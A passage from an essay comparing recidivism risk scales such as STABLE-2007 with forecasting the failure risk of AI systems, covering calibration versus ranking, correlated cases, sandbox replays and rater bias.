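None of these replies fully answers the point about probabilities. In British Columbia, men reoffended less often than the scales' published rates predicted. Lee and colleagues tested only discrimination and write that little is known about how a reassessment should change the estimated rate. Risk also tends to fall the longer someone goes without reoffending, so the same acute score may mean a lower probability of reoffending in the third year than in the first month.

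Abbott does not reject dynamic factors for planning treatment or supervision, where ranking people by risk is often enough. For example, an officer with time for ten extra visits needs to know which ten people to see. Abbott also considers a standard scale more promising than letting each evaluator choose and weigh factors by judgement.

### What may carry over to AI systems

Nobody appears to have tested whether these findings hold for AI systems, so the comparison is inference.

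Human reoffending offers far more cases to learn from than AI releases do. The British Columbia study included 4,221 men, though it had only 71 sexual reoffences within 180 days of a STABLE-2007 assessment. OpenAI's researchers could score their replay forecasts on three releases, far too few to estimate weights for 13 factors. Abbott doubts that reoffending rates from Canadians on probation apply to Americans facing confinement, and it's even less clear which group of past systems a new model belongs to.

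Copies of one model are not independent cases, and neither are the 50 businesses in the earlier example. If the outcomes at *n* businesses have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they give about as much information about the average as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 businesses give about as much information as two independent ones.

A person's history also stays valid for longer than an AI system's. Criminal convictions still belong to the person who received them, but a provider can replace a system's model overnight, and the old baseline then describes a different model.

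In Abbott's datasets, 11.7% and 4.3% of the men reoffended within five years, so parole officers seldom see the outcome and have to rely on ratings. Operators of a busy AI assistant can often measure its rate of common failures within weeks. Ratings of modifiable factors should therefore add less to forecasts of common failures than to forecasts of rare, severe ones, which operators also seldom see.

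Operators of AI systems can also rerun events, as in the replay studies. Researchers who study reoffending can't rerun a man's week with his job restored, so they can rarely test directly whether a factor such as unemployment causes crime. To check whether a high risk rating was a false alarm or a new safeguard worked, an operator can run a copy of the system without the safeguard in a sandbox.

| Finding about people | Likely to hold for AI systems? | Reason |
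| --- | --- | --- |
| The latest assessment beats the first | Yes, especially after an update | The system may have changed completely |
| Old scores keep some value | Sometimes | Depends on how much of the system is still the same |
| Fast-changing factors need frequent, cheap checks | Yes | Prompts, tools and traffic can change within days |
| Review acute factors monthly and slow ones every six months | No | Changes follow release dates more than the calendar |
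| Raw change scores are noisy | Yes | Subtracting two uncertain measurements adds their errors |
| Better ranking doesn't prove that the rates are right | Yes | Discrimination and calibration are separate properties |
| Reassessment adds 0.03 to 0.045 to the C-index | Unknown | The figure depends on how much people change and how well officers rate them |

Biased raters are probably a problem for AI forecasts too. Abbott cites research in which raters' allegiance to one side in a court case may have made even well-studied scales less reliable. A developer's staff have a similar stake when they rate their own product shortly before a launch. A second rating by someone who doesn't know the launch date, or who works for neither the developer nor its customers, would show whether that stake affects the scores.
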